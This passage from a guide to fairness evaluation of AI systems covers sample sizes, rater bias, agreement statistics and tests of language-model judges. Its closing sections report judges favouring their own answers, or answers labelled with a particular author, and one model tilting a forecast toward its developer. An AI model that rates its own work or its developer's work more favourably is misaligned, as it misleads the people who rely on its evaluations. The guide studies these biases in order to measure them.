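Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, set out the standard calculations for medical studies, which work equally well for AI systems. The usual 95% confidence interval for an error rate *p* gives the number of cases needed to estimate it to within a margin *E*:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

Measuring an error rate of about 10% with a margin of error of 3 percentage points takes about 384 examples per subgroup. With only 100 examples, the margin is about 6 points, so a measured error rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 16%.

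Detecting a difference between two groups takes more. The number of cases per group is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *p̄* is their average. The significance level α is the risk of announcing a gap that doesn't exist, and the power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting one that does. With the usual 5% significance level (*z* = 1.96) and 80% power (*z* = 0.84), telling 10% from 15% takes about 686 cases per group. Telling 10% from 12.5% takes about 2,500.

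With 100 cases per group, a test would detect a gap between rates of 10% and 15% only about one time in five. A result of "no significant difference" from a small test is therefore very weak evidence that the groups don't differ. A team that wants to show that its system treats two groups alike should name the largest gap it would tolerate, then check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below it.

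The interval also shows which verdicts are fragile. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits while changing only how the computer carried out the models' arithmetic. Six of the 17 pass/fail verdicts whose interval included the pass mark flipped, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did.

Several things can make the simple formulas too optimistic.

A miss rate covers only people who actually have the condition. If a fifth of patients have it, a test needs 3,430 patients per group to include 686 with the condition. *Same Model, Different People* bases one comparison of true-positive rates by race on 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other.

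**A random sample includes few people from small groups.** *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses kidney-injury data in which a random sample of 511 patients would include about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian people. At that rate, the sample would need about 15,000 patients to include 384 Asian people. Adding White patients would barely narrow the interval around the gap between White and Asian patients, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Recruiting a set number from each group would require far fewer patients, and evaluators can reweight the results when calculating an overall average.

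**Related cases add less information than independent ones.** If the hospital's team writes five conversations from each patient record, the five scores will tend to rise and fall together. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, multiply the required number of cases by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. With five conversations per record and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, which raises the required number from 686 to about 1,510. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was three times the naive one.

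**A judge model adds its own uncertainty.** *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that in two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored choices such as the judge model and the wording of its prompt. The true standard errors were two to three times as large, so the sample sizes above are minimums.

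Pairing reduces the number of conversations needed. Miller recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference on each question, which cancels out differences in question difficulty. The hospital can do the same with its paired conversations. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variance, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with unrelated conversations, so the test needs half as many. However, paired conversations measure only the effect of wording. Patients with limited literacy may also have different illnesses that the chatbot may handle worse, and the paired test would miss this.

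Few evaluators need to program any of this themselves. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates clustered intervals and power for language-model evaluations.

### Overlapping groups

A system can serve women and older people adequately on average and still fail older women. Detecting this requires splitting the data by combinations of categories, which quickly shrinks the groups. The COMPAS data, with six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, divide into 36 groups.

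*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for a test to be able to show bias against it. If a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members for the result to be statistically significant, even if all its members are rejected, because chance alone would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time. If the system rejects half of all people, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough.

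They also compared their test with a common rule that flags any selection-rate difference above 0.1. The rule flagged small groups whose differences could easily have been due to chance, and passed a large group with a smaller difference that was almost certainly real. A fixed limit is still useful because someone has to decide how big a difference matters, but each difference needs to be reported with an uncertainty interval.

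With many groups, teams often report the distance between the best and the worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this overstates the real disparity, because the extremes are partly the luckiest and unluckiest samples. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten groups, and the team tests 100 people from each. The measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the best and worst groups will be about 9 points apart on average, although no disparity exists. Lum and colleagues recommend reporting the variance between groups after subtracting the part that sampling error would produce:

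$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Here *K* is the number of groups and σ_k is the standard error for group *k*. On a real dataset, disparities that had appeared significant were no longer significant under the full method, which also corrects for noise added by resampling.

A small sample does not justify dropping a group or merging it into "other", which can combine people who have little in common. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates performance for all the groups together, so the result for older women also draws on the data for other women and other older people. It gave usable estimates for groups of fewer than 25. But sharing data this way can hide a problem unique to one small group, so a worrying estimate or a strong complaint from that group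 is a reason to collect more cases.

### Missing and inferred group labels

Often the team doesn't know which group a person belongs to. In the kidney-injury data, 2,237 of the 20,413 patients had no recorded ethnicity, more than the 1,584 recorded as Black. Leaving out the patients with no recorded ethnicity assumes they resemble everyone else, which is doubtful if, for instance, emergency patients are less likely to fill in forms. Reporting them as a separate group at least shows whether the system treats them differently.

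Asking people which group they belong to is usually best, if the law lets the team hold the answers. The alternative is to infer it, as with BISG, a common US method that estimates race from surname and address. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) reports BISG's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was above 0.9 for most groups but 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest, where the evaluator can least tolerate more error.

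Wrong group labels often make a gap look smaller. If the true error rates are 10% and 20%, and a random fifth of the people under each label belong to the other group, the measured rates are 12% and 18%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 6. If the mistakes aren't random, the measured gap may instead be too large. This can happen when a method that infers group from address is more likely to identify people who live in segregated neighbourhoods, and the system also serves those neighbourhoods worse.

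Names in a swap test have a similar weakness. Webster chose names with strong statistical links to Black, Hispanic and White Americans, and checked that the models made the same associations. But a name can also suggest social class, region or how long a family has been in the country, so the test measures the model's reaction to everything the name suggests, not only race.

### Multiple comparisons

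Webster compared six race-and-gender groups with a nameless résumé for each of three jobs, making 18 comparisons per model. If a model had no bias and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Webster therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, and treated a result as confirmed only if its p-value was below 0.0028 and as exploratory if it was between 0.0028 and 0.05.

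The correction reduces the test's power. At the stricter level, distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 1,280 cases per group instead of 686. A team can limit this loss by naming in advance a few comparisons that will decide the outcome and treating the rest as leads to follow up with new data.

Fairness can be measured in many ways, just as people can be grouped in many ways. Ferrara and colleagues warn that an auditor can therefore pick the most flattering measure and hide a real bias. They ask evaluators to report every measure they tested.

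### Leaked test items

A system trained on the test items may recall the answers instead of working them out. Any public benchmark carries this risk, which can distort comparisons between groups. If the items about one group come from an older, widely copied benchmark and the others are new, the system will look better for the first group than it is. If all the items have leaked, near-perfect scores for every group can hide a real gap.

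Writing new items is the surest way to avoid testing models on material they have already seen. Webster invented the employers, qualifications and careers on every résumé, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. Each name also appeared on the strong, middling and weak résumés, so any link a model had learned between a name and an occupation could not affect just one résumé.

If a team has to use a public benchmark, it can rewrite a sample of the items, changing names, figures and the order of facts but not the difficulty, and compare scores on the two versions for each group. A clear drop on the rewritten items suggests memorisation. The company that runs the system may also train later versions on new items that a team sends it, so a team that plans to test the next version should keep some items back.

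## Finding and reducing bias in human ratings

Even teams that use a judge model usually check it against human scores, so raters' errors can affect almost any figure in the pipeline.

### How raters go wrong

Raters differ in severity and in how much of the scale they use. Some give nearly everything a 3, 4 or 5 out of 7, a habit psychometricians call centrality. Centrality can hide a real gap between two groups, even if the same rater scores both, because it brings their average scores closer together.

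Halo effects can make a difference in style look like a difference in substance. A rater who finds a medical chatbot's plainly worded reply a little crude may also mark down its accuracy. If the chatbot writes plainly mainly for patients with limited literacy, these lower scores will make it look less accurate for them than for other patients, even when it is equally accurate for both.

The order in which raters see replies also affects their ratings. A mediocre reply looks better after three bad ones, and raters miss more as they tire. If a spreadsheet lists all of group A before group B, any drift in the rater's standards will look like a difference between the groups.

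Raters also react to signs of a person's identity, sometimes in unexpected ways. In *Picturing Perceptions*, Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 283 US adults pairs of photographs and asked which person was likely to earn more. Compared with official statistics, participants overestimated the earnings of White and Latino men and greatly underestimated those of Asian Americans, the highest-earning group. White men favoured their own group, but Asian participants underestimated the earnings of theirs. Guessing income from a face is very different from scoring a chatbot, but the result is a reason not to assume that raters will always favour their own group.

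Finally, a rater who sees a suggested answer first tends to stay close to it, which is called anchoring.

### How assignment alone creates a gap

Suppose two raters score replies of equal quality, and one averages 4.0 and the other 3.4. The lenient rater scores 80% of group A's replies and 20% of group B's, and the strict rater scores the rest.

$$\bar{y}_A = 0.8 \times 4.0 + 0.2 \times 3.4 = 3.88$$

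$$\bar{y}_B = 0.2 \times 4.0 + 0.8 \times 3.4 = 3.52$$

The gap is 0.36 points, although the replies are equally good and neither rater treats the groups differently. It equals the difference in the raters' severity (0.6) times the difference in the lenient rater's share of each group's replies (0.6), so collecting more replies won't shrink it. Such an uneven split can happen without anyone intending it, for instance when the only Spanish-speaking rater takes all the Spanish conversations.

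Uneven assignment can also distort comparisons between systems. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 trained raters. The raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four seven-point scales. A model trained on human-written summaries ranked best on raw averages, but two models trained on human feedback overtook it after adjustment for rater effects. One of those two had received scores from an unusually severe rater who also kept to the middle of the scale.

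The new ranking is less certain than the finding that the raters differed. The researchers couldn't fit one model to all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate model to each, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

The simplest protection is to give every rater the same share of each group, in random order. Differences in rater severity then cancel out of the gap between groups, and the method requires only some planning.

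### Overlap, blinding and hidden items

Balanced assignment keeps rater strictness from distorting the gap between groups, but it doesn't show which raters are strict. To find out, the team needs raters to score some of the same replies. If the two raters above do this and the lenient one averages 0.6 points higher on the shared replies, the team can subtract 0.3 from all of that rater's scores and add 0.3 to all of the other's. This removes the false gap, and both groups average 3.7.

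Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with enough overlap between raters to link the whole pool. If one set of raters scores only group A and another scores only group B, no calculation can show whether a group's low scores come from strict raters or poor work.

Blinding means hiding information that shouldn't affect the score. This usually includes the person's name, which system wrote the reply, what other raters gave it and any suggested answer. Raters still need to see details relevant to the judgment, such as a patient's limited literacy when they are judging whether a reply suits that patient.

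Blinding also fails when dialect or spelling reveals the group. The team can then run a swap test on its raters. A rater who sees both versions of a reply will probably notice the swap, so the team should randomly assign each rater one version and compare the two versions' average ratings.

Hidden items are replies whose correct ratings the team already knows, mixed in with the rest. The team can use them to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity directly, and to detect a bias that all the raters share, provided the known ratings don't share it too. The items need to cover both groups and include subtle faults, since a rater who catches every typing error may still miss dangerous advice. Small sets are mainly useful for detecting careless raters, because their accuracy estimates are imprecise. If a rater gets 16 out of 20 items right, the measured accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence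 interval of about 58% to 92%. Pooling the results across raters gives a better estimate of how the panel treats each group.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which raters agree can be flattering. Two raters who each accept 95% of replies at random will agree about 90.5% of the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P_o* is the observed agreement and *P_e* is the agreement expected by chance. In Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, *P_e* is calculated from how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

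Kappa can give strange results when most replies get the same answer. In each of two invented sets of 100 replies, two raters disagree on ten, with each rater accepting five that the other rejects.

| | Half the replies are good | Nearly all are good |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters accept | 45 | 90 |
| Both raters reject | 45 | 0 |
| Raters disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
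| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

This "kappa paradox" also occurs in practice. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a project on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, scores for the form of summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11.

Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative, gives 0.89 for the right-hand column. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 is not a drop-in replacement for kappa, because it uses a different model of chance agreement. The low kappa is also informative here, since the two raters never agreed that a reply was bad. An evaluator looking for failures needs to know that, so it's best to publish the counts alongside either coefficient. Kappa can also differ between groups simply because one group received more bad replies.

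Other data call for other measures. The table draws on a guide by James (2026), *Counting on Consensus*.

| Measure | Suitable data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, three or more raters | Needs the same number of ratings for every item |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scales, two raters | Depends on how heavily it penalises large disagreements |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Most kinds of scale, any number of raters, missing scores | Depends on how it measures the distance between scores |
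| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Some versions ignore differences in severity |
| Ordinary correlation | Numerical or ranked scores | Ignores severity altogether |

Two raters can correlate perfectly even if one scores everything half a point lower, so a high correlation doesn't rule out the assignment problem. James also recommends confidence intervals, and notes that researchers disagree on the cut-offs for labels such as "substantial" agreement.

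### Models that estimate each rater's errors

Adjusting scores by hand becomes unwieldy with more than a few raters. The many-facet Rasch model adjusts scores for the whole pool at once. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version that also gives each rater separate thresholds between scores, which reveals centrality. They suggest using the estimates to find raters who need retraining, for example by flagging the most extreme 5%.

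The model can also reveal a badly built scale. Sachdeva and Boudol used hate-speech data from 11,143 human annotators. One question originally had five possible answers, but the dataset's creators reduced them to two after finding that the thresholds between answers didn't work properly for human raters.

The Rasch model assumes that the criteria measure a single underlying quality and that enough raters overlap. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), users also typically assume that a rater's severity is constant across subjects and unaffected by rating order. Fatigue makes severity change with rating order, and bias against a group makes it vary across subjects, so a fairness check has to include the model's rater-by-group term, β.

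For categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", the usual choice is the Dawid-Skene model, from 1979. It gives each rater a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix:

$$h_{kc} = P(\text{rater says } k \mid \text{true label is } c)$$

With two categories, this amounts to the rater's sensitivity and specificity. The true labels are unknown, so the usual procedure starts from a rough guess such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates against that guess, uses them to weight the votes, and repeats until the estimated labels settle.

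The result can overrule a majority. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time call a reply safe, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it unsafe. If safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the odds that the reply is safe are

$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.40}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.12$$

so the reply is unsafe with a probability of about 89%.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the basic model's assumptions that each rater behaves consistently and that raters' errors are independent given the true label. Hard items undermine the second assumption because they tend to mislead all raters at once. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) therefore add terms for item properties, including difficulty, in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*. The basic model also gives each rater only one set of error rates, so an evaluator who suspects group bias has to estimate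 those rates separately for each group.

### Why agreement does not rule out shared bias

If every rater marks group B down by 0.3 points, a Rasch model will estimate that group B received worse replies. Dawid-Skene will output the raters' common opinion as the true label.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind can't reveal a bias that all the evaluators share. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves this for AI agents, and the mathematics also applies to people. If all the evaluators respond to the same impression of a case, and that impression fully determines their combined verdict, the same pattern of votes is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Comparing evaluators with one another shows how their biases differ, but finding a shared bias requires outside evidence.

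*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found signs that the people who produced widely used human labels rated summaries as faithful to their source when they were only mostly right. Under the strict rule, a single unsupported sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models check the summaries in four datasets sentence by sentence. In two datasets, the human labels tracked the average sentence score more closely than the lowest one for all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five models.

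The researchers then looked at summaries that humans had passed but in which all five models flagged the same sentence. A manual review of 78 such sentences confirmed 61 as real errors. The sample was small and came from the most suspicious cases, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. But passing text despite such errors could easily distort a comparison between groups. One false sentence is easier to forgive in a ten-sentence reply than in a two-sentence reply, so the group that gets longer replies may receive better scores for equally serious mistakes.

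Shared bias can also come from guidelines, training or similar backgrounds. James warns that a homogeneous group of experts may agree strongly while amplifying its shared biases. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and AI models, allows for two explanations when evaluators agree: the label is right, or the evaluators share a bias. It updates both as new judgements arrive.

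### Reviewing answers suggested by AI

Showing all raters the same suggested answer can easily lead them to make the same errors. Many teams do this to save time when they have an AI label the data and ask people to correct it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement in a randomised experiment with 2,784 US crowdworkers.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions. Participants were told on screen that the figures came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them themselves so they could control the errors. Participants had to accept or reject each figure.

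The experiment varied three things, giving eight combinations. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. And half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

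Having to enter a correction made people reject fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (*p* = 0.028), but there was no difference in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work affected the kind of mistakes people made more than the number of mistakes. This can matter if accepting a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a right one.

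Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a clear effect. But among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the link.

The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. Overall, they scored 68%, only 11 percentage points more than they would have scored by rejecting every suggestion.

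The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much anchoring lowered accuracy. The task was also short and the participants weren't specialists, so the experiment doesn't establish whether doctors and other professionals defer to AI advice in real decisions. For labelling work, Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion doesn't create more work for the person rejecting it. Teams with the resources should also have some items rated without any suggestion, because agreement among people who saw the same one may overstate the quality of their work.

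### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some disagreement between raters is error, and some reflects real differences of view. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates four sources: difficult items, raters' stable tendencies, momentary lapses, and different but consistent interpretations. Two raters may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each may give the same answer a month later. More training might make them agree, but only by teaching one to report the other's opinion.

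To tell these sources apart, the researchers used a dataset in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, saying whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They also explained their answers. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an "error" when labels were compared with the consensus, although ambiguity was defined partly from the labels themselves. But they had lower odds of error when labels were compared with the raters' own later judgement (odds ratio 0.68). Raters tended to stand by their readings of ambiguous pairs, even when others disagreed.

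Chew and colleagues propose a general test based on where the variation in ratings comes from. If most of it comes from the items, a single right answer is a reasonable assumption, and the team should clarify the items and instructions. If it comes from stable differences between raters, or from particular pairs who consistently accept each other's reasoning, the team should keep the separate answers. Their own data leaned towards the second pattern, but came from only four raters. This pattern also can't prove that both sides are right, since two people may agree because they learned the same bad shortcut.

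Combining ratings into an average or a majority vote removes information about how groups of raters disagree. If eight of ten raters find a comment harmless, but the two who belong to the group it describes find it insulting, a majority vote records it as harmless. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ judged the toxicity of comments differently from control groups in several cases. A team can preserve such differences by reporting the spread of scores and the average for each group of raters.

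### Comparing remedies by cost

The table starts with the remedies that usually cost least, though prices vary with the task.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it reduces | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced assignment, random order and blinding | Planning | Gaps caused by severity, drift and visible identity cues | Reactions to the text itself |
| Training with examples and feedback | Paid hours before scoring starts | Misread criteria, halo effects, extreme severity | Mistakes in the guidelines, which training spreads |
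| Statistical adjustment | Some overlapping scores and an analyst | Differences in severity or accuracy between raters | Bias that all the raters share |
| Adjudication by an expert | Two scores per item, plus expert time | Clear mistakes on disputed items | Mistakes on which the raters agree |
| More raters per item | Every extra score on every item | Noise and individual quirks | Bias that all the raters share |
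| A more varied panel | Recruitment, and enough raters from each group | Blind spots common to one background | The question of whose view should count |

Suppose five raters have 1,000 replies to score. Scoring each reply once takes 1,000 ratings. Having all five raters score a common set of 100 replies raises the total to 1,400, while having three raters score every reply takes 3,000. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the common set measures the difference in severity between any two raters with a standard error of about 0.1. If severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging three raters per reply would reduce that variation only to 0.17, and reducing it to 0.1 would take nine raters per reply. Extra raters also reduce the noise in each reply's average score, so they make more sense when individual replies matter, for instance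 in a set of reference answers.

Adjudication takes fewer expert ratings if the expert sees only disputed replies. If two raters score 1,000 replies and disagree on a fifth of them, adjudication needs 200 expert ratings on top of the 2,000 ordinary ones. The expert should also check a random sample of the replies on which the raters agreed, without seeing their scores, because both raters may have made the same error.

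Pay affects all of these remedies. James notes that a flat rate per item rewards speed, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement simply because hurried raters take the same shortcuts. Hourly pay based on how long the work takes is safer than a bonus, which made no clear difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

A varied panel is often the hardest remedy to organise, but it's one of the few that can reveal a bias shared by the original raters, and it need not be large. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* reports that models trained on smaller datasets labelled by the specialised groups could outperform models trained on larger datasets labelled by randomly assigned raters. If the team combines the groups' scores into one figure, it should choose the weights before scoring starts. Otherwise, the result will depend on whatever mix of raters the panel happens to have.

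## Testing a language model that acts as judge

A language model can score thousands of replies at a fraction of the cost of human ratings, but any bias it has affects all its scores. In one respect it's easier to test than a human rater, because it can score two versions of a reply in separate calls, so the first doesn't influence the second score.

### Pairwise, direct and rubric scoring

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In direct scoring, it gives a single answer a number, such as 7 out of 10. In rubric scoring, it decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list, and a formula turns the yes/no verdicts into a score.

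The judging format determines which biases are possible. Answer order can matter only if the judge sees more than one answer. Rubric scoring avoids that problem, but the rubric's layout and wording can affect the score.

### Running a swap test

| Possible bias | What the team changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order | Which answer comes first | Both answers |
| Length | Padding that adds no information | Facts and advice |
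| Tone | Warmer, blunter or more formal wording | Facts and advice |
| Rubric layout | The order of the score levels, or letters instead of numbers | The criteria |
| Author identity | The name of the model or company attached to an answer | The answer |
| The judge's own output | The judge's answer, replaced by another model's answer of equal quality | The question and the rival answer |

The team should report how many verdicts change and how far the average score moves. If a new rubric layout raises a tenth of the scores and lowers another tenth, individual scores are less reliable, but the average may stay the same.

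The team also needs to rerun some items unchanged. Suppose a judge changes 5% of its verdicts on an identical second run and 12% after the team reverses the order of the answers. Order then accounts for only about 7 of those 12 percentage points.

If the hospital's chatbot writes shorter replies to patients with limited literacy, a judge that rewards length will give those replies lower scores, even if it has no information about the patients.

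A swap test can show that a judge is inconsistent, but not which of its two verdicts was right. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids this problem without human labels by deliberately damaging a copy of a good reference answer, so that the original is known to be better. The judge then compares the two answers in both orders.

### Order, length and tone

Early studies found that language-model judges favoured longer answers, their own answers and answers in a particular position. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), which summarises that work, traces much of it to Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper on judging chatbots.

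Order bias has since shrunk a great deal. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 12% to 15% from several releases of the larger MiniMax models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found almost no order bias in five language-model judges from 2026. Teams that use small judges to save money still have to worry about order bias.

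The evidence on length is less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a negligible length bias in all 21 of its judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that making the better answer wordier affected all five of its 2026 judges, and *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most of its twelve judges chose the longer response more often than humans did on most measures. These studies use different tests, so a judge could pass a padding test and still choose longer responses more often than humans do. Padding adds only empty words, while the comparison with humans uses natural answers, where length goes together with detail and structure.

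Some judges penalise padding. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, rewrote 50 good answers in 11 ways and had judges score each version from 1 to 10. Wordiness lowered GPT-4o's average from 9.12 to 8.78. An incorrect or irrelevant reference to an authority lowered it to 3.94, and a factual error to 4.00. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fell sharply after a factual error, as they should. A swap test measures bias only if the change is irrelevant to the answer's quality, so a lower score for a false citation isn't evidence of bias.

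Tone still affects recent judges' verdicts, but how much depends heavily on the example. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the choice of prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in how often a change of sentiment altered the verdict. Some rewrites affected almost every judge and others almost none, so a team that tests tone on a handful of replies could easily misjudge its effect.

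### Rubric layout and author labels

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested how judges score the same answers when the scoring instructions change. On a test with 2,780 responses, listing the score levels from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from the small model Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores. Most changes were small, and GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of less than 0.3 points in both cases.

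Adding a reference answer marked "score 5" had a larger effect, changing 46% of GPT-4o's scores. That isn't necessarily bias, since a reference answer gives the judge useful information. *From data extraction to analysis* (Gobin, Gosnat and colleagues, 2025) found that judges were more lenient without experts' answers to compare with, and ChatGPT's average comprehension score rose from 7.48 to 8.19 out of 10. Two of the three judges came from ChatGPT's developer, so self-preference may have contributed.

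A team should use the same layout for every group and every version of the system, because scores from different layouts aren't comparable.

Author labels can also affect a verdict. In the same study, Gobin and colleagues compared scores with the tools' names visible and hidden, and found little difference. But they used only one article, and they work for the company whose tool ranked first. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) covers ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that labels naming the judge or another model as the author bias judgements in both directions.

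A team also cannot assume that a model will favour its developer. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035, changing the company named in the question. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the company was Anthropic, its developer. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower for Google. This was a forecasting task, not a grading task, but it suggests that the direction of any bias varies by model. Removing names before scoring takes almost no effort, and the team then does not need to know whether or how its judge is biased towards particular names.

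### Whether judges favour their own answers

Hiding the author's name doesn't stop a judge from favouring text that resembles its own. This bias is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may be the better one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged one another's medical answers. Claude Opus 5 chose its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first 69.3% of the time. On a measure based on answer scores, its bias towards itself was only 0.02. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose its own answers less often, in 73.7% of comparisons, but its bias on the same measure was 0.67.

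Researchers have tried to separate self-preference from fair recognition of quality by looking only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than the rival answer. If the judge still picks its own, quality can't justify the choice. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in this method in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. The questions a model answers wrongly are usually hard for it, so it is also likely to be a poor judge of other answers to them. A judge that chose at random on every such question would pick its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself.

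Their solution is a swap. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly, remove its answer and insert another model's wrong answer. If *s*(*a*, *r*) is the probability that the judge picks answer *a* over the better answer *r*, self-preference on that question is

$$\Delta s = s(a_{\text{own}}, r) - s(a_{\text{other}}, r)$$

The question is equally hard in both cases, but only the first includes the judge's own work. The researchers average this difference over all such questions and test whether it is above zero.

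They applied the method to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs. These are some of the results.

| Judge and task | How often it picked its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
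| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, the judge's uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of what the earlier method had counted as self-preference. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance, and in 44% of the experiments the remaining bias was zero or negative.

However, a judge may still be biased even if its self-preference is no longer statistically significant. Qwen2.5 7B still favoured its own wrong answers in mathematics by 9.4 points, but with only 29 questions the result narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (*p* = 0.051). The 89.6% is also an average over very different judges. Larger models, which people are more likely to use as judges, tended to keep more of their self-preference.

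Another possible problem is that a substitute may come from the judge's own model family, because the matching rule depends only on whether an answer was wrong. If judges also favour answers from related models, the subtraction removes some real bias. Where no objective answer existed, the researchers relied on other language models to decide which answer was worse. The judges they tested, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

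### Self-preference with a rubric

A list of yes/no criteria might seem to leave little room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They then calculated

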